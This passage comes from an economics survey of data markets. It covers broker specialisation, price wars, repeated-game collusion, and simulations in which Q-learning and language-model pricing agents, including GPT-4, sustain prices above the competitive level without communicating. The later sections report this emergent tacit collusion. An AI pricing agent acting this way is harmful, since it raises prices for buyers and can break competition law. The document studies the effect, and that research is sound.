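A broker that adds a category can sell more articles, but it also sends its subscribers more that they don't want. In the *Single broker case*, the best number of categories depends on the sum of the two costs. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald (2000), in *Dynamic pricing by software agents*, give the boundaries between three regimes, where *m* is the share of all articles that interests the average consumer:

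- If the two costs together exceed *V*, there is no trade. Even an article that is certain to interest the consumer costs more to send and process than it is worth.
- If they are below *m* × *V*, the broker sends every category to everyone. The IBM group called this the spam regime.
- If they lie in between, the broker offers a limited number of categories.

Suppose again that *V* is 10 cents, that the average consumer likes one article in ten, and that sending and processing together cost 3 cents per article. Ten assorted articles then cost 30 cents but are worth only 10 cents to the average consumer. Ten articles about shipping also cost 30 cents, but they are worth 90 cents to a consumer who likes nine of them. The broker should therefore specialise. If the combined cost fell to half a cent per article, the ten assorted articles would cost 5 cents, and it would pay to send everything.

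Sending data costs almost nothing today, but an AI agent may still spend about one cent on reading an article. If an agent values a useful article at 5 cents and finds one in ten useful, the average article is worth 0.5 cents to it. The agent would be in the middle regime, because reading an article costs more than the average article is worth but less than a useful one is. If reading cost less than 0.5 cents, the agent would be in the spam regime, and brokers would lose this reason to specialise.

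### Competition as a second reason to specialise

Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald also simulated five brokers, five equally popular categories and 1,000 consumers. From time to time, each broker compared its current price and choice of categories with a limited number of alternatives, and chose whichever would earn the most given what the other brokers were offering. The researchers called this strategy "myoptimal" (myopically optimal) because it ignores how rivals will react.

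When costs were high enough that a lone broker would have offered one category, the five brokers undercut each other for a while and then settled into one category each. Broker profits and consumer benefits were then both as high as possible. At somewhat lower costs, a lone broker would have offered two categories, but the five brokers still ended up with about one each, so competition narrowed their range more than costs alone would have.

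In the spam regime, where a lone broker would have offered all five categories, competition cut the average number of categories per broker from 5 to 2.1. The brokers' offerings still overlapped too much, so the price wars never ended.

### Why two brokers in one category never settle

The *Two broker case* puts two myoptimal brokers, who take turns setting prices, in a single category. An interesting article is worth 1, and consumers' interest in the category is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

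The cheaper broker turns away consumers who are only mildly interested, and the more expensive one can sell to them. Prices therefore don't settle at cost, where competition between two sellers of identical data would normally drive them. Each broker can make money either by charging slightly less than its rival and taking every consumer worth serving, or by charging much more and selling to the consumers its rival turns away. A graph of its profit at different prices has two peaks, with a sudden drop between them.

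The brokers undercut each other until the price reaches 0.389. At that point, the broker whose turn it is to set a price earns more by jumping to a high one. Its rival no longer needs such a low price, so it raises its own too, and the undercutting begins again. On average, each broker earns half of what it expected when it set its prices, and less than half of what a single broker would earn.

### When one topic is worth more than another

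Sellers offering different topics can fall into a similar cycle. Suppose A and B can each offer one of two topics at a time. Each buyer wants only one of the topics and will pay up to 1.00 for it. Every sale costs the seller 0.20, and prices move in steps of 0.01. The sellers take turns changing their topic or price, and they consider only their immediate earnings.

If each topic has 50 buyers, a seller that stays in its own topic can charge 1.00 and earn 50 × 0.80 = 40. To win the buyers in the other topic, it would have to charge 0.99 and would earn 50 × 0.79 = 39.50, so both sellers stay in their own topics.

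Now suppose that B's topic has 60 buyers and A's has 40. A earns 40 × 0.80 = 32 on its own topic but would earn 60 × 0.79 = 47.40 by switching to B's topic and charging 0.99. B, left without buyers, cuts its price to 0.98, A cuts to 0.97, and so on. When B reaches 0.74, it earns 60 × 0.54 = 32.40. A could cut to 0.73 and earn 31.80, but it would earn 32 by returning to the smaller topic and charging 1.00. So A returns, B raises its price to 1.00, and A switches to B's topic again.

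The full cycle takes 28 moves, and each seller earns an average of about 21 per move. If A had stayed in its own niche, it would have earned 32 and B 48. A still enters B's niche every time because it considers only its immediate profit of 47.40. A seller that expected its rival to retaliate might not start the price war.

Even a small difference in the number of buyers is enough to break up the niches. With 51 buyers in one topic and 49 in the other, A earns 39.20 by staying in the smaller topic and 40.29 by undercutting B in the larger one. The resulting price war is mild, because once A has cut its price to 0.97, B would earn 38.76 by undercutting A again and 39.20 by moving to the smaller topic, which A has left empty, so B moves. Price wars are therefore frequent but shallow when the topics differ slightly in size, and become deep when the difference is large.

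The example also assumes that changing topic is free. In the 60–40 case, A's immediate gain from entering the new topic is 15.40, so any larger one-off entry cost would keep A in its own topic. Niches should therefore be more stable for sellers that need new sensors or reporters to change topic than for brokers that only select articles from someone else's feed.

The IBM group found the same instability in larger markets. In *General myoptimal case; discussion*, brokers with one category each leave their niches as soon as consumers slightly favour one category, because they all cut their prices to win it. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald show one such cycle with three brokers and three categories. Each broker could choose any combination of categories and any of 501 prices, which gave it 4,008 options. The cycle ran as follows:

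1. Two brokers undercut each other in category 2 while the third sold categories 1 and 3 together.
2. As the price of category 2 fell, the third broker's combination became more attractive, and all three fought over it.
3. When its price fell slightly below 0.54, one broker went back to category 2, where it now had no competition.
4. A second broker followed it, and the cycle started again.

Some consumers have nothing to buy during these wars. In the 60–40 example, nobody sells to the 40 buyers in the small topic while A and B fight over the large one. Those buyers lose little, because they were paying the full value of the data. But in the IBM model, a broker without competitors charges less than an article is worth, so its consumers lose when it leaves. The group found that price wars often reduced the total benefit to consumers, despite the lower prices.

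### Brokers that know less

The price wars depend on brokers knowing what everyone charges and what consumers want. In the simulation introduced in the section *Behavior of the news filtering economy*, many brokers and consumers had only limited knowledge of the market. They adjusted their choices cautiously, using simple rules, and settled into niches that benefited both sides.

Kephart and colleagues didn't recommend ignorance as a solution, because slow brokers also respond slowly when the market changes, and any one of them would gain by switching to a better-informed agent. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald measured that gain in a different simulation, in which five sellers offered the same product, such as a book. A quarter of the buyers checked one price, a quarter checked two, and half checked all five. The most that buyers would pay was spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the product cost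 nothing to supply.

Some sellers were myoptimal. Others used trial and error, moving their price in the same direction until profit fell and then reversing. These sellers needed no information about buyers or rivals. The table gives each seller's average profit per buyer in the market. If all five had formed a cartel and charged 0.5, each would have earned 0.05.

| Sellers in the market | Each myoptimal seller earns | Each trial-and-error seller earns |
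|---|---|---|
| Five trial-and-error | – | 0.0387 |
| One myoptimal, four trial-and-error | 0.0690 | 0.0225 |
| Four myoptimal, one trial-and-error | 0.0361 | 0.0136 |
| Five myoptimal | 0.0337 | – |

The five sellers earned more when all were ignorant than when all were informed. But the first to become informed raised its profit from 0.0387 to 0.0690 at the others' expense, and the last ignorant seller could raise its own from 0.0136 to 0.0337 by doing the same. Each seller therefore has a reason to become informed, although all five end up poorer.

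Information about prices then becomes a product too. Among myoptimal sellers, the one that changes its price most often earns the most, so each has an incentive to check its rivals' prices more often. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald imagined a bookseller that requests a million quotes a day from a price-comparison site, a competitor that requests a million every hour, and a third that requests a million every ten minutes. They suggested charging a fraction of a cent per comparison, so that sellers would stop when a fresher quote was no longer worth its price, but quotes are still free under x402.

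### Buyers who care about quality

Price wars also depend on how readily buyers switch to a cheaper seller. In work on price dynamics and quality in information markets, Sairamesh and Kephart studied sellers that offered information at different, fixed levels of quality. They tested five pricing strategies, from ones that need perfect knowledge and unlimited computing power to ones that need very little of either.

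When buyers cared mostly about quality, all five strategies led to the stable prices that game theory predicts. When buyers cared mostly about price, most of the strategies led to large, repeated price wars. A plausible reason is that a buyer who needs minute-by-minute data won't switch to a daily file to save a cent, so a small price cut wins few customers.

Offering different quality levels doesn't by itself protect sellers from price wars when buyers are price-sensitive. In one of the IBM simulations, five myoptimal sellers offered qualities of 1.0, 0.9, 0.5, 0.35 and 0.25. At first, the two best sellers fought a price war with each other, and so did the next two. The best two then suddenly cut their prices far enough to compete with the seller at 0.5. The seller at 0.35 cut its price even further in response, which started another war with the seller at 0.25. The cycle later repeated.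 When sellers could also change their quality, there were cycles in price, in quality and in both at once.

Data quality might mean freshness, accuracy or coverage. A trading agent that loses money on an old price should behave like a quality-sensitive buyer, while an agent collecting background reading may buy from the cheapest source. But an agent that can't judge data before paying can't reward quality, and may choose by price alone.

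### How sellers find a niche

Brokers in the IBM simulations chose from a handful of categories. Real sellers can combine articles, tables and feeds in far more ways, and may never find a profitable combination. *Improving Learning Performance by Applying Economic Knowledge* (Brooks, Gazzale, Durfee and colleagues, 2003) studied this problem with two sellers of article bundles.

The articles fall into nine categories, arranged on a line so that neighbouring categories are similar. Each of 100 consumers has a favourite category and values an article in it at 10. Articles in other categories are worth less the further they are from the favourite. Each consumer's range of interests covers between 20% and 80% of the categories, and articles outside it are worth nothing to that consumer. Beyond some size, extra articles make a bundle less valuable because very large bundles are a burden.

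Brooks and colleagues first worked out what sellers would do if they knew all this. They proved that in any Nash equilibrium in which sellers don't randomise, the two sellers serve consumers with different favourite categories and earn equal profits. The profits must be equal because a seller that earned less could copy the other's bundle and charge slightly less for it. In the 60–40 example, separate niches would earn unequal profits, so they aren't stable. In the bundle market, they are stable because equal numbers of consumers favour each category on average and there is room for both sellers. Each seller should offer 113 articles from one category and 169 from a neighbouring one for 1,286, and can expect a profit of 36,008 per round.

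The sellers then had to learn what to offer, each using a genetic algorithm, which tests a pool of candidates (here 50 bundles) and repeatedly creates new ones by combining and altering the most successful. Sellers that started with random bundles and no knowledge of the market earned only a small fraction of the equilibrium profit. There were more than 10<sup>22</sup> possible combinations of articles and price, and when Brooks and colleagues sampled a million starting bundles, only 55 earned anything. This makes the search hard because, when nearly every bundle earns zero, profits don't indicate which ones are closer to success.

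A little knowledge made the search much easier:

- Sellers that started with a rough idea of the right number of articles in each category earned a large share of the equilibrium profit. About 27.5% of such starting bundles earned something.
- Sellers that knew roughly how many categories to cover, but not which ones, did slightly worse. About 17% of their starting bundles earned something.
- Sellers that started with smaller bundles also did better than those that started with large ones, but many got stuck with mediocre offers.
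- Sellers that could see how much the five most satisfied consumers valued a bundle, even if nobody bought it, reached about 70% of the equilibrium profit after some 400 rounds.

Brooks and colleagues got the last result on an easier problem, because they fixed the price and let the sellers learn only what to put in the bundle. They also admit that sellers can't normally observe how much people dislike a product they didn't buy. But an AI agent could tell a seller why it rejected an offer, which would provide this kind of information if the agent answered honestly.

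In a further test, both sellers started in the right niches, and the algorithm randomly altered a growing share of their bundles. The sellers returned to their niches even when it altered 30% of the bundles, which suggests that sellers in this market can easily keep their niches once they have managed the harder task of finding them.

Uncertainty can also lead sellers to take separate niches. *Endogenous Differentiation of Information Goods under Uncertainty* (Gazzale and MacKie Mason, 2002) analyses two sellers that each choose a price and a position on a line, such as the mix of national and international news. Most customers want something near a "sweet spot" on this line. The sellers know where it is but not how quickly demand falls with distance from it. They compete for two periods and can use what they learn in the first to choose better in the second.

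A seller can learn about the outlying customers by moving closer to them. In the cases that Gazzale and MacKie Mason could solve, both sellers therefore moved further from the sweet spot than they would have without a chance to learn. This reduced competition between them, and both could charge more in the first period as well. They kept their distance and charged high prices because each wanted to explore its own side of the market, not because they were colluding.

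### Assumptions about buyers and agents

All the price wars in these models start because a buyer wants one copy and takes the cheapest. Some buyers of information want several independent sources. Christen and Sarvary describe a theory in which unreliable information products become complements, so competition between sellers can raise prices. They designed an experimental market for forecasts to test it. Suppose one forecast is too unreliable to act on, but two independent ones together are worth 10 cents. A buyer then needs both, and neither seller can win the other's sale by undercutting it. Models that assume each buyer takes only the cheapest copy would wrongly predict a price war here.

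A seller with no competitors may cut its prices repeatedly, and someone who saw only the prices could mistake this for a series of price wars. Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald simulated a single seller with 10,000 potential subscribers who had to learn from experience whether the subscription was worthwhile. Some had bad luck with their first articles and cancelled. They then received no more articles that might change their minds, so the number of subscribers slowly fell. The seller could keep its profits up only by occasionally cutting its price to win people back, then raising it again.

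The agents are much simpler than today's. *Agentic markets* contrasts earlier rule-based systems with agents built on generative AI, which infer what a principal wants from loosely worded goals instead of maximising a fully specified measure of benefit. Such an agent might stay in a niche because its instructions call it a shipping specialist, even when another topic pays better.

Some evidence suggests that language model agents can specialise without central direction. In *Economy of Minds*, agents bid for the right to work on a task, pay each other and earn rewards, and new agents replace those that run out of money. Specialised roles emerged from these rules. But the agents were cooperating on problems in fields such as mathematics and finance, not selling data to customers who could choose a cheaper rival.

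### The prediction that agents would collude less than people

In 1998, Kephart and colleagues predicted that price wars would be much more frequent among agents than among people, because the things that prevent them would be weaker. They thought that:

- explicit collusion might require sophisticated languages and protocols, and might be illegal,
- tacit collusion would require foresight, which is difficult for a program that doesn't know its rivals' strategies or can't compute their consequences,
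- buyers' agents would shop around more than people do,
- sellers' agents could change prices more cheaply, and
- location would matter less for information than for physical goods.

The first obstacle has largely gone, though the legal barrier remains. Language model agents can already communicate in ordinary language, and in some experiments they have divided markets among themselves. The third expectation is doubtful too. In the simulated markets of Bansal and colleagues, buyers' agents contacted few sellers and often accepted the first proposal. The last two expectations hold up better, although easy price changes can also discourage price cuts, because a seller has less time to profit from a cut that its rival can match at once.

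Kephart, Hanson and Greenwald of the IBM group tested the point about foresight. They took the market in which a quarter of buyers check only one price, reduced it to two sellers, and let one or both use Q-learning. Each learner estimated the total profit from every possible price, given the rival's current price, and valued the next period's profit half as much as the current period's (a discount factor of 0.5).

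Two myoptimal sellers earned 0.0892 each. When a Q-learner replaced one of them, it learned to cut price wars short by dropping its price to 0.037 once its rival's had fallen below about 0.2. That was low enough to make the rival return to 0.5, and profits rose to 0.1089 for the Q-learner and 0.1076 for its rival. When both sellers were Q-learners, one of them ended each war before prices fell below 0.44, and the two earned 0.1254 and 0.1171. A cartel that charged 0.5 would have earned 0.125 per seller, so the two Q-learners together made about 97% of the cartel's profit without exchanging messages.

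These profits are also far above the competitive benchmark. Each seller can count on the eighth of all buyers who look only at its price, and they bring in at most 0.125 × 0.25 = 0.031. In the Nash equilibrium of a single round, each seller earns no more than that, because of competition for the other buyers. But the myoptimal sellers, which have no foresight, also earned nearly three times the benchmark, because prices were high for much of each price-war cycle. High average profits alone therefore can't show that sellers have learned to avoid undercutting each other.

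The experiment contradicts the 1998 prediction for two sellers, but it doesn't show whether the prediction holds in larger markets. The learners kept a table with a separate estimate for every combination of prices, and with three or more sellers the table became too large to train. The group had begun to try more compact methods, but had no results for three sellers when the survey appeared.

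## How can sellers keep prices high without agreeing to?

The two Q-learning sellers in the IBM group's experiment earned about 97% of a cartel's profit without exchanging a message. Game theory can explain why such tacit collusion lasts. A seller that cuts its price can expect to lose more from retaliation than it gains from the cut. This only works if the same sellers meet again, so economists model it as a repeated game, in which sellers set prices many times and can react to what happened before.

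### When retaliation outweighs a price cut

Suppose two sellers both charge a high price, and each earns *π*<sub>C</sub> a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns a larger profit, *π*<sub>D</sub>, for one day. Its rival then notices, and from the next day on both charge the competitive benchmark and each earns only *π*<sub>N</sub> a day. Economists call responding to a price cut this way a grim trigger strategy, because a single cut ends the high prices for good.

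Whether the cut pays depends on the discount factor *δ*, the value today of a dollar of tomorrow's profit:

- Keeping the price high is worth *π*<sub>C</sub> + *δπ*<sub>C</sub> + *δ*²*π*<sub>C</sub> + …, which adds up to *π*<sub>C</sub>/(1 − *δ*).
- Cutting it is worth *π*<sub>D</sub> + *δπ*<sub>N</sub>/(1 − *δ*).

The first is at least as large as the second if

*δ* ≥ (*π*<sub>D</sub> − *π*<sub>C</sub>) / (*π*<sub>D</sub> − *π*<sub>N</sub>).

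The top of the fraction is what the seller gains on the day it cuts its price. The bottom is that gain plus what the seller loses on each later day.

For example, suppose A and B sell similar but not identical data, which costs them nothing to supply. Each sells 10 − 2*p* + *q* hundred copies a day, where *p* is its own price in cents and *q* is its rival's. A's daily profit in dollars is *p*(10 − 2*p* + *q*), which is largest when *p* = (10 + *q*)/4.

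| | A's price | B's price | A's daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive benchmark | 3.33 cents | 3.33 cents | $22.22 |
| Highest joint profit | 5 cents | 5 cents | $25.00 |
| A undercuts B | 3.75 cents | 5 cents | $28.13 |

The threshold is (28.13 − 25)/(28.13 − 22.22), or about 0.53. If both sellers value a dollar earned tomorrow at 53 cents or more today, neither gains by undercutting a price of 5 cents. Less patient sellers can still maintain a lower price. At a price of 4 cents, each seller earns $24, a seller who undercuts it earns at most $24.50, and the threshold falls to 0.22.

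*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of demand but allows a cheating seller to cut its price only to the competitive level. In the example, that cut would earn $27.78, and the threshold would be 0.50. The model also lets the two sellers differ in patience. The condition has to hold for both, so one impatient seller is enough to bring the price down.

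Interest over a single day is negligible, so a data seller's discount factor depends mainly on how likely its market is to survive. If a feed has a 10% chance each day of losing its market for good, its seller should value tomorrow's profit at about 0.9 of today's. A seller that knows tomorrow is its last day will undercut its rival then, because the rival can't retaliate afterward. The rival can foresee this, so it has no reason to keep its own price high today, and the same reasoning rules out a high price on each earlier day.

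The condition shows which prices can last, but not which one the sellers will reach. Charging 3.33 cents every day is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, and so are many prices between 3.33 and 5 cents. The sellers have to settle on the same price without talking to each other.

### More sellers and slower detection

When sellers offer identical data, the threshold depends only on the number of sellers. If *n* sellers charge the same high price and share a total daily profit of *Π*, each earns *Π*/*n*. A seller that cuts its price slightly takes nearly all of *Π* for a day, but once the others retaliate, everyone earns nothing. The threshold is therefore (*Π* − *Π*/*n*)/*Π*, or 1 − 1/*n*.

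If the others take *k* days to notice, the cheating seller collects *Π* for *k* days. High prices then last only if *δ*<sup>*k*</sup> ≥ 1 − 1/*n*, which requires much more patience:

| Sellers | Lowest discount factor if rivals notice after 1 day | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.933 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.978 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.990 |

AI agents that sell through x402 could notice a rival's price cut within a minute, because checking prices costs almost nothing. A discount factor of 0.9 per day is about 0.99993 per minute, so with one-minute detection the condition holds for more than 13,000 sellers. This suggests that impatience would rarely be what prevents collusion, although nobody should expect 13,000 sellers to collude. Sellers would still have to settle on a price without talking and cope with newcomers.

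That is an inference from the payment protocol, and sellers can get around it. Amazon's firewall lets a site charge different types of bot different prices, so a program that a rival uses to check prices may not see the price a customer gets. A seller can also keep its price the same and put more data in each reply. In the model of Keppo and colleagues, a seller with poor access to price data can't reliably detect a cut, so its threat to retaliate deters rivals less, and sellers must be more patient to sustain collusion.

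### Pooling datasets

Sellers of data can also stop competing by openly merging their datasets and selling the result at a single price, which needs no retaliation. Gu, Madio and Reggiani (2021), in *Data brokers co-opetition*, analyse this choice for two data brokers (firms that gather and sell personal data) and one buyer whose valuation the brokers know.

Suppose two brokers each sell a dataset worth $10 to a buyer, but the datasets overlap and are worth only $14 together. If the brokers price separately, each can charge only the $4 that its data adds to the other's. The buyer pays $8 and keeps a benefit of $6. If the brokers pool the data, they can charge the full $14, which leaves the buyer with no net benefit.

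If the datasets complement each other and are worth $30 together, separate sellers can already extract the whole $30, so they gain nothing by pooling. They may even refuse a pool that would save money, because one of them hopes to get a larger share by selling alone. In the model, brokers therefore pool substitutes more readily than complements, although people might expect cooperation with complements.

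Pooling can also save work. Suppose merging the overlapping datasets would cost the buyer $3 but the brokers only $1. Separate brokers can charge only $1 each, which leaves the buyer with $9 after merging the data. A pool charges $14 and keeps $13 after merging costs. Pooling therefore saves $2 in merging costs but leaves the buyer $9 worse off.

Gu and colleagues cite a 2014 report in which the US Federal Trade Commission found that seven of nine data brokers bought data from or sold it to one another. The finding doesn't show whether they did so to soften competition or to fill gaps in their data.

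When sellers don't know exactly what each buyer would pay, pooling complementary data can lower the total price, as joint pricing did for the flood maps and house-sales data. Sarvary and Parker (1997), in *Marketing Information*, analyse two firms selling reports that estimate the same unknown number, such as future demand for mobile phones.

If the reports are unreliable and draw on independent sources, buyers take both or neither. Suppose buyers' values for the pair are spread evenly between zero and 90 cents. By the model's formula, each firm charges 30 cents, so the pair costs 60 cents and a third of the buyers take it. A single owner of both reports would charge 45 cents for the pair and sell to half of the buyers. It would make 12.5% more profit than the two firms combined, and buyers would pay a quarter less.

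The arithmetic is sound for true complements, but two rough estimates of the same number may not be complements. In *Complementarity of Information Products*, Ching, Horstmann and Lim (2021) found that Sarvary and Parker's model inconsistently gives some prior knowledge to people who buy no report but none to people who buy reports. With this inconsistency removed, each extra report adds less than the one before, and the reports are substitutes throughout the range that Sarvary and Parker studied. Outside that range, reports can still be complements when buyers already have a fairly precise idea and the reports are highly correlated.

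A pool of competing forecasts therefore deserves more suspicion than a pool of house sales and flood maps, which describe different things. The effect of a pool also depends on what the buyer already owns. In an example from Gu and colleagues, one broker has files A and B and the other has B and C. A buyer that owns A and C needs only B, which both brokers can supply, so a pool would end all competition for that buyer.

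### Buyers who share one copy

Buyers can also band together, buying data once and sharing the copy. Copyright is hard to enforce against buyers who use anonymous wallets, although Sarvary and Parker assume that it prevents resale.

Suppose a single seller charges 1,000 agents 5 cents each for a daily copy of its data. Each copy costs 0.1 cents to make, and gathering the data costs $20 a day. The seller takes in $49 a day after copying costs. If the agents form rings of ten and each ring buys one copy to share, each agent pays only half a cent. But the seller then takes in only $4.90 a day, which doesn't cover the cost of gathering the data, so it eventually gives up.

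The seller could respond by charging 50 cents, which a ring of ten would be willing to pay. That works if every customer belongs to a ring of the same size. If only half the agents do, the seller takes in about $27 at 5 cents and about $25 at 50 cents, so it earns more by keeping the low price and tolerating the sharing.

Like resale, rings of buyers who share data work best when the data keeps its value. Competing trading agents also have little reason to give each other fresh figures. Where buyers do share, a seller may charge a high price per copy to recover its costs, not because it is colluding.

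### Programs that learn to retaliate

Sellers can learn to retaliate without being programmed to. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning sellers find their own strategies in a simulated market. The IBM group had done something similar, but a learner in that work knew its rival's current price when choosing its own. Calvano and colleagues had both sellers set prices simultaneously, and examined the sellers' strategies as well as their profits.

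In the main experiment, two sellers offer similar products that cost 1 to supply. The competitive price is about 1.47. Each seller chooses among 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the one that maximises joint profit. It remembers only the two prices of the previous period. That gives 225 possible situations and 3,375 combinations of situation and price. After each period, the program updates its estimate for the combination it has just tried:

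new estimate = (1 − *α*) × old estimate + *α* × (profit + *δ* × best estimate in the new situation).

The learning rate *α* sets how much weight new experience gets, and the discount factor *δ* is 0.95. At first the programs choose prices at random. Over time they experiment less and choose the price with the highest estimated value more often. A run ends when neither program's preferred prices have changed for 100,000 periods.

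Calvano and colleagues measured how much of the gap between competitive profit and full joint profit the sellers had closed, where 0% means competition and 100% means perfect collusion. They tried 10,000 combinations of learning rate and experimentation, running each 1,000 times. The averages ranged from 70% to 90%, with 85% in the setting they studied most closely.

They then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other program cut its own price in the next period, and the two usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. When both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other program dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the original cut. This retaliation made more than 95% of the cuts unprofitable, and the program that cut first typically lost 3% to 4% of its discounted profit.

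When one program was forced to cut its price slightly, both programs then charged even less than that. If prices had merely been drifting back to a resting point, they would have risen straight away, so this looks like punishment. It is much milder than a grim trigger. The programs never learned a grim trigger because both were still experimenting with random prices, and one accidental cut would have trapped them in a long price war.

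The gain fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. In early laboratory experiments with people, tacit collusion was rare among three sellers and almost never seen among four, although later experiments found more of it. The programs also colluded when their products were identical, with a gain above 77%. Collusion weakened most when one seller entered and left at random. The gain then dropped below 60%, retaliation was weak, and cheating was often profitable. Collusion may be similarly weak in data markets that newcomers can join easily.

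### How far to trust these experiments

The programs learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, and with extensive experimentation they needed several million. At one price a minute, the typical case would take more than a year and a half. At one price a second it would take ten days, but a seller also needs sales to learn from, and the 138 million x402 payments on Base average only about three a second across all sellers.

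Calvano and colleagues reply that profits start to rise long before the programs settle, and that firms can train pricing programs in simulations first. They tested the second point by pairing trained programs with new rivals. The gain at first dropped from 85% to about 20%, so most of what a program had learned applied only to its old rival. But the new pairs settled in less than a tenth of the time the original pairs took, at a somewhat lower gain than the original pairs had reached.

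It is also unclear whether other learning methods would behave the same way. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) note that later studies found the Q-learning results depend on how the programs experiment and whether both sellers use the same method. The 10,000 combinations don't settle this because they all use one kind of program.

Bichler and colleagues tested seven other methods on two sellers of identical goods, in all 28 possible pairings. After ten million periods, 25 of the 28 markets ended at or near the competitive price. Visible prices helped competition: when both programs used their rival's price to calculate what every possible price would have earned, they reached the competitive region within 10,000 periods, while pairs in which neither did so took a median of 600,000. Easy price checks therefore help sellers collude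 only if their programs use them to retaliate, not just to find the most profitable current price.

High prices may also come from programs that have failed to learn. In one of the exceptions, both sellers used a method called UCB, which favours options that might still turn out well. Their prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the highest allowed price. UCB learns only from its own profits, so it doesn't monitor a rival's price cuts. Either seller could have earned more by changing its price. Calvano and colleagues discuss an earlier case, in which Q-learners that had no memory and gave no weight to future profits restricted their output more than those that could have punished each other.

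Their own results are harder to explain as mistakes. When they removed the programs' memory, or made them give future profits much less weight, most of the gain disappeared. With a discount factor of 0.35, the gain was 16%, and the limited choice of prices alone could account for up to 12%. In about half of the runs in their main setting, each program's strategy was the best possible reply to the other's, and on average a program gave up only 0.2% of its profit by not replying perfectly. Settings with harsher punishment also tended to produce higher profits.

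A high price costs buyers the same whether it comes from collusion or from poor learning, but it is likely to last longer under collusion. A better program can take customers from sellers that have failed to learn, but it gains little by undercutting sellers that will retaliate.

### Petrol stations in Germany

Evidence from real markets is scarcer. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Stations didn't announce when they adopted it, so the economists looked for sudden changes in how each station set its prices. Most of these changes came around the time the software spread.

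Stations that adopt the software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might buy it because it expects margins to rise anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by a station's headquarters, which is less likely to depend on conditions at any one station.

Adopting the software raised margins only at stations with local competitors. Where there were exactly two stations, margins rose only if both adopted it. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, which is also how Clark and Ershov interpret it in their summary. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too.

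The study doesn't establish how the software did this. The margins could result from retaliation, or from two programs that both failed to find a profitable price cut. In their simulation, Calvano and colleagues forced a program to lower its price and watched the response, but nobody could do that with real stations. Petrol stations can also collude more easily than most data sellers, because they have only a few local rivals and a newcomer has to build a station before it can undercut them.

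## Do language model agents collude on price?

The Q-learning sellers in Calvano and colleagues' study typically needed 850,000 periods to settle on high prices. A language model needs no such training, because the text it was trained on already includes a great deal about pricing and competition. Some airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted pricing tools built on generative AI, but these are too new for public data to show their effect. So far, the evidence on whether language model agents collude comes from simulations.

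### The first experiment

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer put two GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used. The agents sold similar products that cost 1 to supply, and the competitive price was 1.47. According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), Fish and colleagues claim to be the first to run such an experiment.

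To describe how buyers respond to prices, write *w* = e<sup>(2 − *p*)/0.25</sup> for a seller that charges *p*. Seller A's share of the buyers is

*w*<sub>A</sub> / (1 + *w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>),

where the 1 stands for the option of buying nothing. Joint profit is highest when both sellers charge 1.92, about 31% more than the competitive price.

Each run lasts 300 periods. Before setting a price, each agent sees both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it has written to itself. The prompt states the product's cost and discourages extremely high prices. It doesn't give the demand formula, mention collusion or retaliation, or reveal that the rival is a program. The agents can't exchange messages.

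Both prompts made long-run profit the top priority. One added that the agent should not take actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and said that the cheaper seller usually sells more. Fish and colleagues ran each version 21 times. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but they were much higher with the first, where some exceeded 1.92 and the sellers' profits were close to the maximum. Agents with the first prompt also said, when asked, that undercutting increases sales, so the difference in wording affected how they used this knowledge.

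Fear of a price war may be one reason for the agents' high prices. Of 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. To test whether such sentences affect prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's plan with a warning about price wars and let the simulation continue. The agent then charged substantially more than it had in the original run. This is good evidence that fear of a price war can raise prices, but such warnings were so rare in the original plans that they may explain only part of the high prices.

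The agents also lowered their prices after a rival's cut, and the response faded over several periods. This could be retaliation, or it could be that each seller cares only about its current profit, since such a seller would also charge less when a rival became cheaper. Calvano and colleagues had stronger evidence of retaliation, because their programs responded to small forced cuts by charging even less.

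The main runs, from December 2023 and January 2024, used a GPT-4 model that is now several generations old. However, an August 2026 revision reports that the results also hold with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting.

### Patience, data and the number of sellers

Keppo and colleagues used the same demand formula and costs to test whether sellers still collude when they differ from one another. Their agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a fairly small open model that writes out its reasoning.

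Each agent's prompt included the number of sellers, its product's cost and the discount factor, which was 0.95 for a patient agent and 0 for a short-sighted one. It also instructed the agent to maximise its discounted profit. Most agents saw up to 100 rounds of their own results and their rivals' prices, but agents with less data saw only their own results. In each round, the agent returned a price, a reason for it and a plan, which it received again in the next round.

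A run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds. Keppo and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Sellers | Rounds until prices settled | Average price | Above 1.47 by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two short-sighted | 159 | 1.47 | 0% |
| Two patient | 195 | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 141 | 1.62 | 10% |
| One with full data, one with less | 151 | 1.58 | 7% |
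| Three patient | 208 | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient | 542 | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient | Never | 1.51 | 3% |
| One patient, one fixed Q-learner | Never | 1.51 | 2% |
| One patient, one Q-learner that keeps learning | Never | 1.58 | 8% |
| One large model, one small, both patient | 458 | 1.78 | 21% |

Where prices never settled, the table gives the lowest price in the last round, averaged over the runs, so the typical price was somewhat higher.

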